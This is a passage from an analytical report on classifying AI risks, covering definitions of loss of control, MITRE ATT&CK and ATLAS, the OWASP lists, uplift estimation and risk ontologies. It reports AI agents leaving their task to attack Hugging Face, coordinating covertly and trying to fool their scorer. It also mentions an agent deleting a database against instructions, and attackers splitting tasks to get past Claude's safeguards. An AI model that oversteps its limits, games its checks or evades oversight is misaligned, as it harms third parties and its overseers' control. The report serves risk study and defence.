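| Apollo's degrees | Deviation | Outside its scope | No, unless the thieves lose control too | Probably Deviation |
| *The Missing Boundary* | Only if the agent changed something in that minute | No | No, if the thieves count as its operators | Yes |

Whether the ignored command counts as loss of control depends on the word "reliably" in the EU's definition. If a stop command fails once in a thousand attempts, people can usually shut the agent down, but perhaps not reliably. Stix and colleagues discuss two real events of this kind. One agent deleted a company's database after being told not to change anything, and an OpenAI agent bought something when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. They argue, probably correctly, that the Code was not meant to cover such events, because a systemic risk must have a significant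 impact on the EU market. A developer should still record a failed stop command, because one model can run as thousands of agents at once, and a one-in-a-thousand fault would then occur regularly.

A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control far more broadly. Its definition, quoted by Stix and colleagues, includes any AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". Read literally, that covers a chatbot that writes 600 words when asked for 500.

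The hospital's staff can still switch the system off, but doing so would endanger patients. This fits the words "extremely costly" in the International AI Safety Report's definition well, even though a footnote excludes passive cases. Whether it fits the rest of the definition depends on what control means. The staff can still give the system instructions and change its settings, but they can no longer safely do without it. Of the definitions in the table, only MIT's subdomain on human agency clearly covers that loss.

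The stolen model is hard to classify because it is unclear whose control matters. The developer can't modify or shut down the thieves' copy, but the thieves can. The Code refers to "humans" without specifying which ones, and it lists vulnerability to theft among the general sources of systemic risk, not in its definition of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues are clearer. They define loss of control as a system being outside "anyone's control", which excludes a model that criminals control. Their answer is more useful for threat modeling because it treats the actor as a criminal, and the relevant safeguards are those that work against criminals, such as better protection of the model's files. The theft would become a loss of control if the thieves told the model to spread itself and then couldn't stop it either. Bengio and colleagues do allow for people who deliberately direct an AI system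 to undermine human control.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large number of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and many began to look for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, even though they recognized that this was outside their task. They did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

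The attack began on July 11. Many of the agents' runs ended the next day, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on July 13. OpenAI has said its own systems remained affected after that. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents to read much of the material, so its counts are approximate.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and reached some internal data, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI didn't realize what had happened until at least a week after the first signs of trouble, and by then Hugging Face had called in the FBI, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

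The headline is correct under the definition in *The Missing Boundary*, because the agents took unauthorized actions, the effects reached another company's servers, and no safeguard stopped them in time. The headline is wrong under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people regained control without extreme cost.

The EU's definition is the hardest to apply. OpenAI clearly failed to direct the agents. It is less clear whether it had lost the ability to shut them down, since they were running on computers it had set up for the test, and it could presumably have ended the runs if it had understood what was happening. But an operator who doesn't know that anything is wrong can't use an off switch, so it makes more sense to treat detection as part of the ability to shut a model down reliably. By that standard, OpenAI lost control for at least several days. The Code would still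 require a significant impact on the EU market before this counted as a systemic risk, and access to 41 servers may not be enough.

Under Apollo's scheme, the event is probably a Deviation, because the known damage seems far below $1.4 billion. But a Deviation is supposed to be easy to contain, and this one involved two companies and the FBI. A single dollar figure can't show that the event had low severity but moderate persistence.

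The MIT taxonomy has the opposite problem, because the incident fits more than one subdomain. Trying to fool a scorer is reward hacking, which MIT names in its description of conflicting goals. The break-in itself falls under dangerous capabilities, and the cooperation between agents falls under multi-agent risks. OpenAI concluded that the break-in was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. A coder who followed MIT's rule of choosing one subdomain would have to leave out part of that conclusion.

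The incident also made one judgment about active loss of control out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could not sustain the autonomous operation that such scenarios require. Five months later, hundreds of agents worked together for days on a project of their own. This doesn't show that they could have resisted a determined effort to stop them, which would take further capabilities.

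### Is it a harm, a hazard or a cause?

Loss of control is arguably a harm because people value having a say in what happens to them. If AI systems ran a country well but its citizens could never again overrule them, many people would think the citizens had lost something important. Bengio and colleagues include the "marginalisation" of humanity among the possible outcomes. The definition of harm in ISO/IEC Guide 51 does not cover such a loss.

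In most active cases, the harm is separate from the loss of control. An agent can escape its operator's control for an hour and do nothing of consequence. When damage does follow, it usually fits another category of harm. Stix and colleagues sorted their 12 scenarios by outcome and found four extinctions, two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure, and one each of war, economic disruption, manipulation and a cybersecurity incident. Criminals could cause several of these with an AI system that obeyed them perfectly. Loss of control therefore overlaps with other catalog entries, including those for cyberattacks and weapons.

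It is therefore better to treat an active loss of control as a hazard, which sits between the model's capabilities and the eventual harm. It can also be called a cause of other harms, but that term is broader and also covers a rushed release or a badly designed test. A permanent loss of control, whether active or passive, is the exception because people can no longer govern themselves, which is a harm even if nothing else goes wrong.

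An assessor who treats loss of control only as a harm will measure damage and give the Hugging Face incident a low score. An assessor who treats it as a hazard will measure how often agents exceed their authority, how long people take to notice, how long they take to stop the agents, and how far the effects spread in the meantime. The incident then looks much worse, because people would have taken just as long to notice if the agents had been attacking a hospital.

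An assessor interested in causes will look at the agents before anything has happened. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for an active loss of control: the system has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and its deployment gives it the opportunity. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) measures something close to propensity. It grades incidents, regardless of the damage, by overreach (how far an agent knowingly went beyond its permitted scope) and deceptiveness (what it did to avoid detection).

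These approaches can give very different results for the same agent. Suppose an agent tries to exceed its authority in 20 of 1,000 runs, and the safeguards block 19 of the attempts. Under the definition in *The Missing Boundary*, the assessor records one loss of control. If a customer runs the same agent 1,000 times with safeguards that block only half of the attempts, the assessor should expect ten losses of control. Leaving out blocked attempts makes sense for a count of incidents, but it discards most of the evidence about what will happen in other deployments.

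Measuring only the agent's propensity would also mislead. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) summarizes an experiment from *The Missing Boundary*. Across 1,800 runs, the researchers varied the pressure on an agent to reach its goal, the strength of its constraints and its opportunity to do something unsafe. Unauthorized effects appeared only when the constraints were weakened and the agent had an opportunity, and they disappeared when the researchers restored the constraints. Other loss-of-control tests measure only one part of this, such as whether an agent can break out of a sealed environment or whether it respects a boundary under pressure.

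Stix and colleagues recommend that assessors focus for now on where an agent operates, what tools it can reach and what it has permission to do, because researchers don't agree on which capabilities or propensities would be enough for a loss of control. This is practical, since an operator can remove a permission today without waiting for researchers to agree. It is less useful for comparing models, because the results depend on the operator's choices as much as on the model. Jackson and colleagues add that most work on catastrophic AI risk, including loss of control, is still qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios.

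Passive cases need measurements of people, because tests of the model can't show how well people work without it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumors without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after they began using AI support. They also mention "reliance drills", in which an organization tests whether its employees depend on AI too much. For example, a hospital could run its triage desk without AI for a morning and record how many patients the staff assess correctly.

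## Attack-technique vocabularies such as MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists

Computer security already has a shared vocabulary for describing attacks step by step. Its core is ATT&CK, a free knowledge base that the US nonprofit MITRE builds from observed attacks. ATT&CK calls an attacker's aims tactics and the ways to achieve them techniques, and it divides many techniques into sub-techniques. Each technique has an ID, so two analysts who write T1190 mean the same thing, whatever their companies call it.

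Here is part of the ransomware attack on a hospital in ATT&CK's terms.

| Step | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| The gang gets in through the patient portal | Initial Access | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) |
| It moves to other machines | Lateral Movement | Remote Services (T1021) |
| It copies out patient records | Exfiltration | Automated Exfiltration (T1020) |
| It encrypts the originals | Impact | Data Encrypted for Impact (T1486) |

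ATT&CK's entries are far more detailed than a heading such as "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". But ATT&CK uses "impact" to mean damage to systems and data, so it has no entry for patients injured by an attack. It also gives no probabilities, and an analyst has to work out which techniques a particular gang would use and in what order.

The part of ATT&CK about organizations' networks had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the release notes for version 20. It also described 178 groups of attackers and 57 campaigns. It had 14 tactics until April, when MITRE split "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", according to the version 19 notes, also titled *Updates* (2026). Anyone comparing a study from before the split with a later one has to convert the old tactic to the new ones first.

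### ATLAS

MITRE's ATLAS applies the same format to attacks on AI systems. Its website opened in June 2021 with 30 techniques and 13 case studies, according to MITRE's *June 2021* (2021). MITRE took 14 of its 16 tactics from ATT&CK. The other two covered gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on it.

ATLAS has grown quickly since then. By August 2026, it had 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations, according to the training company EC-Council. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, because the software company ThreatConnect lists 97 techniques and 58 sub-techniques for version 5.5.0. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*), so any count soon goes out of date.

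Much of the new material concerns large language models and AI agents. Cunningham and Dotter describe a project with 16 companies that produced more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The agent techniques in version 5.0.0, from October 2025, include planting misleading material in an agent's memory and changing its configuration. In February 2026, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped incidents involving the open-source agent OpenClaw to ATLAS, looking for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on.

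ATLAS accepts weaker evidence than ATT&CK, and since version 5.0.0 it has graded that evidence. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

A hospital with a small security team could reasonably start with the realized techniques. But it shouldn't treat the others as unlikely, because a technique stays at a lower level until somebody notices and reports a real attack that uses it.

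The consultancy Thoughtworks recommends ATLAS for threat modeling. Its consultants say in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. This is practitioners' experience rather than a controlled comparison, but it fits the general argument for catalogs.

### The OWASP lists

OWASP, a nonprofit for software security, publishes a Top 10 for applications built on large language models. Volunteers choose the entries. For the first edition, in 2023, they wrote up 43 possible threats and voted to narrow them to ten. The ranking therefore reflects the judgment of people who build and defend such applications, rather than how often each problem occurs.

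An OWASP entry usually describes a weakness in an application, whereas an ATLAS technique describes something an attacker does. "Excessive agency", for example, means that developers have given a model more permissions or independence than it needs. This could make a successful attack much more damaging, but it could also cause damage without an attacker. In ISO/IEC Guide 51's terms, it is closer to a hazardous situation than to an event. A hospital could use the OWASP list to find weaknesses in its triage assistant, then use ATLAS to work out how someone might exploit them.

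The 2025 edition kept prompt injection in first place and moved the disclosure of sensitive information from sixth to second. These were the main changes to the other entries:

| 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| Model denial of service | Unbounded consumption, which also covers runaway costs |
| Model theft | No separate entry; partly under unbounded consumption |
| Overreliance | Misinformation |
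| Training data poisoning | Data and model poisoning |
| Insecure plugin design | No separate entry |
| None | System prompt leakage |
| None | Vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect how an application stores and retrieves documents |

The heading changed from overreliance, which describes people's behavior, to misinformation, which describes the model's output. A developer comparing reports based on the two editions might think one of the problems had gone away. A list limited to ten entries also has to drop or merge one whenever it adds another, even if the old problem is as common as before.

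OWASP published a separate Top 10 for agentic applications in December 2025. It covers attackers who redirect an agent's goals, misuse its tools, abuse its identity and permissions, or poison its memory. It also covers unsafe supply chains, unexpected code execution, insecure messages between agents, failures that spread across agents, and exploitation of people's trust. The last entry, "rogue agents", comes close to loss of control.

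### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

ATLAS and the OWASP lists mainly cover attacks on AI systems, such as hiding instructions in a document so that a hospital's triage assistant sends out patient records. Frontier developers' cyber threat models mostly cover attacks that use AI, such as a gang using a model to exploit the patient portal of a hospital that may not use AI at all. A developer could test its model against every technique in ATLAS and still not know how much the model would help the gang.

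One operation can involve both an attack on an AI system and attacks that use it. ATT&CK has an entry for a September 2025 campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. MITRE describes the group as a likely Chinese espionage actor that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organizations. The operators invented personas and split their attacks into small tasks to get past Claude's safeguards, and this attack on the AI system made the attacks on the organizations possible.

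ATT&CK now includes techniques of both kinds. Version 19 had a technique for querying public AI services, in an entry reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense. Version 20 added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, according to the Japanese security news article *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026). Version 20 also added an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

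The best evidence on how attackers use AI comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It maps 13,873 observed actions to version 18 of ATT&CK. Of the 832 actors, 69% used Claude to develop capabilities, mostly malware, and only 6.5% used it for lateral movement. Those who did use it for lateral movement had higher risk scores, though this may partly reflect how Anthropic calculates the scores. The sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, so the percentages may not hold for attackers in general.

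Guru and colleagues found an ATT&CK category for every action, but they argue that the framework does not capture why the most dangerous actors pose more risk. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors each used. Its advantage was software that let Claude link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. ATT&CK had no IDs for this kind of orchestration. Version 20, released four months after their report, may have closed part of the gap.

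Recent attacks suggest the problem is growing. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which autonomous agents carried out intrusions with standard tools. *ARTEX and Friends* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) warns of agent-driven intrusions at machine speed. A defender who listed only the techniques could think such an attack was ordinary, even if it left the hospital minutes instead of days to respond.

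### Schemes that try to cover everything

Cisco, which sells security products, has its own combined taxonomy. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. It also lists 25 categories of harmful content, because an attacker may use a technical exploit to get past a content filter. Each technique's number ties it to one main objective, although Chang and colleagues note that a technique can serve several.

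The Cisco report also rates five frameworks or groups of frameworks on seven dimensions, and gives only Cisco's own a "Yes" on all seven. ATLAS gets a "No" for multi-agent systems and tools. That looks too harsh, since ATLAS had added techniques for attacking agents two months earlier. The criticism is fairer on content safety, which ATLAS was never meant to cover.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) offers nine domains for estimating financial losses. Huwyler objects that ATLAS largely leaves out failures without an attacker, such as a model becoming less accurate as the world changes, and that the OWASP list for language models omits other kinds of machine learning. Both points are correct, and the omissions follow from the purposes of those catalogs.

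Huwyler placed all 133 incidents sampled from the AI Incident Database in the nine domains, 61% of them under "misuse". That domain includes both prompt injection, an attack on an AI system, and deepfakes, which people use AI systems to make. Domains this broad make full coverage easier to achieve, and full coverage doesn't show that the domains separate threats that need different defenses.

### Estimating uplift at each step

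Murray and colleagues used ATT&CK to estimate how much AI helps at each stage of an attack. Their six-step method is to choose scenarios, build a risk model for each, estimate the baseline, choose indicators of AI capability, estimate how the risk changes with those indicators, and combine the estimates in a simulation.

For each of their nine scenarios, the researchers went through ATT&CK's 14 tactics and kept those where a failure would stop the attack. They considered attack trees, which map the routes through a particular network, but data on particular networks is scarce. They split a tactic into techniques only where this helped, for example where AI might be better at one technique than another. For the most capable attackers, they mostly stayed at the level of tactics because outsiders often don't know which techniques these attackers will use.

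The researchers also had to specify how techniques combine. Suppose the gang has two independent ways into the hospital, with invented success rates of 30% and 40%. If it needs both to work, its chance of getting in is 12%. If either is enough and it can try both, its chance is 58%. If it has time for only one, its chance is 30% or 40%, depending on which it picks.

The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then a product:

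P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Here s₁ to sₙ stand for success at each tactic, and B is the AI system's benchmark result. Each estimate assumes that the previous tactic worked, so the formula doesn't treat the steps as independent.

Murray and colleagues looked at two dozen cyber benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. They rejected the others, often because the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions or had a language model grade the answers. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from bug bounty programs, in which companies pay people who find flaws in their software.

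Nine security experts then made estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. For example, they judged how likely the attackers would be to get in if they had an AI system that could solve a given benchmark task. The scenario had ten risk factors and five tasks per benchmark, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, with a range and a reason for each. The experts discussed the results and revised their estimates. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security experts.

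Five tactics had more influence than the rest in the models: Execution (running malicious code), Impact, Initial Access, Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation (gaining higher permissions). The pattern was uneven, and in some scenarios AI appeared to reduce an attacker's chance of getting in. The AI of the time increased total risk most for phishing by amateurs.

Risk appeared to fall with AI in two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time could mislead attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average even where AI made little difference. The apparent fall in risk is therefore weak evidence that AI hinders such attackers.

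Human experts estimated only one of the scenarios. Claude's probabilities for it were on average within 6% of theirs, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts expected a much larger rise in total risk, more than ten times larger in some comparisons. If Claude's estimates were similarly low for the other eight models, those models understate the risk. The breakdown into steps is more useful than the totals because a critic can point to the exact estimate that seems wrong.

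The totals are also out of date. The "current" AI in the study could solve 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. Models have improved a great deal since late 2025, so the study's significantly higher estimates for an AI system that solves every task are probably a better guide today.

Lateral Movement can be influential in these models even though only 6.5% of banned accounts used Claude for it, because Guru and colleagues counted how often attackers asked for help, while Murray and colleagues estimated how much the help would change the outcome. The two groups also calculate risk differently. Anthropic's score adds its components, so an account that builds working malware still receives points even if it has no known victim, which is useful to an investigator deciding which account to look at. Murray and colleagues multiply their components, which suits a forecast of harm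 because an attack that nobody attempts adds nothing to expected damage.

### Why security could build this

Attackers break into networks constantly and reuse methods that work, so defenders have plenty of incidents to compare. Defenders also have good reason to share what they learn, because a gang that attacks one bank or hospital may attack another. Contributors to version 19 of ATT&CK included competing security companies, banks, a health insurer and South Korea's internet security agency. The 16 contributors to the recent work on ATLAS included the hospital company HCA Healthcare.

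Someone also has to keep the vocabulary consistent. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) describes MITRE as a federally funded research and development center, so the work doesn't depend entirely on volunteers. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) created an independent advisory council to provide long-term support for ATT&CK.

Even in security, the data is better on how attacks work than on how often they succeed. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. A long list of techniques can also create false confidence. In a case study from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts*, defenses covered a high share of ATT&CK techniques but had serious weaknesses in detecting them.

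### Could other risks have an equivalent?

Experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues found that other risk domains lack an equivalent of ATT&CK. The format can be used elsewhere, since MITRE has made a similar framework for fraud, but fraud is a favorable case because banks see a lot of it and can count the money lost.

Manipulation is probably the next easiest. Disinformation researchers already have DISARM, a framework modeled on ATT&CK that describes how influence campaigns plan, produce and spread their material. Publishing these steps adds little danger, because propagandists already know them. Success is harder to measure than in fraud. Experiments on persuasion could help estimate the effect of one message, but not a gradual loss of trust.

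CBRN weapons present the opposite problem. A completed attack is easy to recognize, but few have occurred. Examples include the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo and the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. Analysts could still agree on broad stages, such as obtaining materials, producing a weapon and releasing it. To estimate uplift, they would need to know where novices fail and what would get them past that point, but that information would also help an attacker.

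Security researchers publish details of attacks too, and they can reply that secrecy mostly protects attackers. That argument is strong for software, where defenders can patch a flaw once it is public, but much weaker for pathogens, because protecting a population takes far longer. Jackson and colleagues call for tiered disclosure of risk models. For biological weapons, that could mean a public list of broad stages, with techniques and failure points available only to vetted people. Two developers could then say publicly which stages they had tested, and an evaluator with access could check whether their tests matched.

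Loss of control only partly fits this format. Analysts could use ATT&CK to describe how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the agents attacked a network. ATT&CK would be less useful for explaining why the agents left their assigned task or how they coordinated. Jackson and colleagues note that such frameworks were designed for human-driven threats and do not account for AI systems as autonomous attackers. A new vocabulary could add aims such as avoiding monitoring or gaining unauthorized access, with a separate entry for each method investigators have seen.

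This would require developers to share their records, since most of the evidence is in their logs. Publishing the list would carry a different danger here, because future models might learn evasion methods from it, so developers would have to keep it out of their training data. Passive loss of control would need another format, because it has no attacker and may have no distinct steps to list.

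## Machine-readable links from risks to controls and tests

An ATT&CK number lets two analysts refer to the same attack technique, but a developer also needs to know which tests measure it and which safeguards work against it. An ontology can record those links. Unlike an ordinary list, it gives each concept a permanent identifier, defines the meaning of relations such as "mitigates" and "measures", and has a structure that software can search.

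### The hospital attack as data

Each fact in an ontology has a subject, a relation and an object. Here are eight statements about the ransomware attack on a hospital, with a second risk for comparison.

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| The model | has risk | Hospital ransom attack |
| The model | has risk | Leak of patient records |
| Criminal gang | is a source of | Hospital ransom attack |
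| Hospital ransom attack | requires | Skill at exploiting software flaws |
| Hospital ransom attack | has consequence | Locked patient records |
| Locked patient records | have impact | Late treatment |
| Refusal filter | mitigates | Hospital ransom attack |
| Capture-the-flag test | measures | Skill at exploiting software flaws |

A developer could then search for risks with no linked test. In SPARQL, a standard query language for such data, a simplified version looks like this:

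```
SELECT ?risk
WHERE {
  :TheModel :hasRisk ?risk .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?test :measures ?risk }
}
```

The query returns both risks. The leak belongs in the results because it has no test. The ransom attack appears only because the capture-the-flag test links to a skill and not to the attack. If the developer rewrote the query to accept tests of any skill that a risk requires, the ransom attack would drop out of the results, and a manager might assume that somebody had tested it, when the only test covers one step of the attack. The query also can't show whether a missing test was never run or was run but never entered.

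### AIRO, VAIR and the Data Privacy Vocabulary

In a paper from October 2026, Golpayegani and colleagues describe two linked resources that help companies document high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) defines the general concepts and relations, and the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) provides specific terms for them.

AIRO has 56 classes and 61 types of relation. One half describes a use of AI, including the system, its purpose, its users and the people it affects. The other half describes risk through sources, vulnerabilities, consequences, impacts and controls. The `hasRisk` relation joins the two. Controls can act on any part of a risk. In the hospital example, blocking the gang's access to the model acts on the source, backups limit the consequence, and sending ambulances elsewhere reduces the impact on patients.

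VAIR has 402 classes, including 118 purposes, 44 risk sources and 20 controls, but only four consequences and five impacts. This imbalance suits classifying systems under the Act, which depends heavily on a system's purpose. Someone analyzing the hospital attack would have to add most of the specific harms.

Golpayegani and colleagues encode the Act's high-risk conditions by describing each system with five concepts: domain, purpose, capability, AI user and AI subject. Their invented example, Proctify, monitors students through a webcam during online exams.

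| Concept | Proctify |
|---|---|
| Domain | Education |
| Purpose | Detecting prohibited behavior during a test |
| Capability | Facial recognition |
| AI user | Instructor |
| AI subject | Student |

Rules written in SHACL, a language for checking data against conditions, identify combinations that the Act lists as high-risk, such as monitoring students for cheating. A system can match more than one entry. VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the danger to victims of domestic violence, probably matches an entry on law enforcement and another on access to public assistance.

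The rules have to be updated as the Act changes, and it went through seven published versions while the researchers were working. They kept some purposes in VAIR after legislators removed them from the high-risk list, so a purpose listed in VAIR may not be high-risk under the law. The ontologies cover AI systems but not the Act's separate risk process for general-purpose models, which matters more to frontier developers.

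Golpayegani and colleagues tested the ontologies by describing Proctify, VioGén and Uber's system for checking drivers' faces. They chose all three because each was likely to count as high-risk, so these examples can't show whether the rules wrongly flag harmless systems. The researchers acknowledge that their set of examples was limited. Automated scans rated the ontologies as easy to find and reuse, and flagged some omissions, most of them deliberate. These scans check an ontology's form, so they don't show whether two companies would describe the same system in the same way.

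A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, maintains the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), which it first built around the EU's data protection law. The group also reviewed AIRO and VAIR, agreed to adopt concepts from them, created new DPV extensions for AI and the AI Act, and expanded the existing ones for technology and risk. A hospital could now use one vocabulary to record both why it processes patients' data and what could go wrong with its triage software.

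The ontologies have more documented use by researchers than most catalogs do. Golpayegani and colleagues examined 63 works that cite AIRO and 58 that cite VAIR, including ten that cite both. Of these, 22 reused AIRO and eight reused VAIR, while most of the others cited them as background or related work. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) uses the five concepts separately from the ontologies to describe 379 AI applications whose incidents were reported in the news. Reuse through the DPV is still rare, with two known studies.

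### IBM's AI Risk Atlas

IBM Research is one of the groups that reused AIRO. IBM's AI Risk Atlas began as a reference for companies considering AI. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) sorts the entries by whether a risk originates in the training data, while the model is running, in its output, or outside the technology, as with poor documentation. IBM has since added a category for agents.

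IBM also publishes free software, now called AI Atlas Nexus, that puts the Atlas and other catalogs into a single graph. *AI Atlas Nexus* lists the NIST profile, the MIT repository, AIR 2024 and an OWASP Top 10 among these catalogs. IBM's ontology also has classes for actions, evaluations and benchmark descriptions, so a risk can link to all three.

*Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the software on a medical chatbot that triages patients. The user describes the chatbot and picks a risk catalog. A language model then suggests which of the catalog's risks apply, and the user reviews the suggestions. Selecting NIST's "confabulation" brings up its definition, similar risks in other catalogs, and any linked controls and benchmarks.

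The similar risks come from crosswalks, files that map one catalog's categories to another's. Each link has a type. The examples below are from IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, which shows the data as of November 2025, when the graph held 556 risks.

| Match | Meaning | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | The two are interchangeable | IBM: impact on the environment | NIST: environmental impacts |
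| Close | Similar enough to swap for some purposes | IBM: toxic output | NIST: dangerous, violent or hateful content |
| Broad | The second is broader | IBM: evasion attack | NIST: information security |
| Narrow | The second is narrower | NIST: dangerous, violent or hateful content | IBM: harmful code generation |
| Related | The two are associated | IBM: toxic output | MIT: exposure to toxic content |

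Crosswalks are useful because no single catalog has everything. In the November data, IBM's "toxic output" had no linked actions or detectors (programs that flag a problem while an AI system is running). Its close match in the NIST profile had 30 suggested actions, and related entries from Google's ShieldGemma, such as hate speech, had detectors. A company that started from the IBM entry could find all of these by following one link, if the link was accurate.

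### From a named risk to an audit grade

A link to a benchmark still leaves the user to decide what score is acceptable. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* shows every step from a named risk to a grade. It has 70 subcategories in 10 categories. Eticas publishes 32 of the subcategories with permanent web addresses and keeps the other 38 internal while it develops them.

The worked example is a model that reveals personal data a user has entered. It uses published results from the public benchmark DecodingTrust for GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from 2023, so the numbers illustrate the method but are weak evidence about current models. Researchers put email addresses into the model's context and then tried to make the model reveal them.

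| Examples of disclosure shown to the model | Addresses disclosed | Severity (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

The Eticas rules base the grade on the highest severity, which here gives an E, the worst grade. They also add a "systemic" label because at least two checks had a severity of 3 or more. Averaging the three rates would give 45% and hide how quickly the model's refusals collapsed.

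The severity of a given rate also depends on where the personal data came from. The top level starts at 30% for data that the model memorized in training, but at 60% for data that a user entered. Eticas reasons that users have some awareness of what they typed in, whereas people in the training data may not know they are exposed. These thresholds are judgments, and Eticas calls them a first pass, but because it published them for this risk, critics can dispute specific numbers.

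For most other risks, Eticas keeps its tests and thresholds private. Two auditors can tag findings with the same Eticas identifier to show that they looked at the same risk, but an outsider can't check whether they would have given the same grade. The taxonomy also lists some types of data leak that Eticas has no test for yet, such as a model mixing up different customers' data. A query could find these as easily as the untested risks in the hospital example.

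### MIT's mitigations and Navigator

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* presents a database of 2,206 mitigations from 47 documents, about half of them from 2025. The team screened more than 12,000 records and asked 104 experts for further suggestions. The team coded each mitigation by its aim, how it works, who should carry it out and when, the risk it addresses, and the stage of risk management it supports. They used a language model to help with the coding and checked its output against that of human reviewers.

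The database records proposed mitigations, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that it doesn't show which ones organizations use or how well they work. The team has proposed PRIMER, a standard for reporting mitigations consistently, to improve future records.

A separate tool, the AI Risk Navigator, uses the 24 MIT subdomains to connect datasets. In *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) describe the first version, where a user picks a subdomain and sees risks from the literature, real incidents and governance documents on one page. They call this "co-location rather than synthesis" because readers have to work out the connections themselves. In April 2026, a systematic mapping from risks to mitigations was still only an idea for a later release.

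Subdomains are a coarse way to make that connection. The hospital attack is in the same subdomain as biological weapons, so searching by subdomain for its mitigations could also return screening of synthetic DNA orders. A person browsing the site would skip that result, but software counting the mitigations available to a hospital would include it and get the wrong total.

### How crosswalks fail

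Software can follow correct links and still suggest the wrong defenses. The hospital attack belongs under NIST's information security category, as do evasion attacks, in which someone slightly alters an input to make a model get it wrong. Software that went from the hospital attack up to the NIST category and back down could suggest defenses against evasion attacks, and these would not protect the patient portal.

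Close matches have a similar problem. IBM's "toxic output" covers abusive and obscene content, including bullying. It is a close match for NIST's dangerous, violent or hateful content, which also includes advice on illegal activities. The NIST category has "harmful code generation" as a narrower match. Each link is defensible, but a user who starts with bullying and follows both links reaches code that could create vulnerabilities in a computer system.

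Errors also accumulate when close matches are chained. If nine in ten close matches are good enough for a given purpose, and the bad ones are spread at random, a chain of three is sound about 73% of the time. SKOS, the W3C standard that defines the match types, limits this problem by letting software chain exact matches but not close ones.

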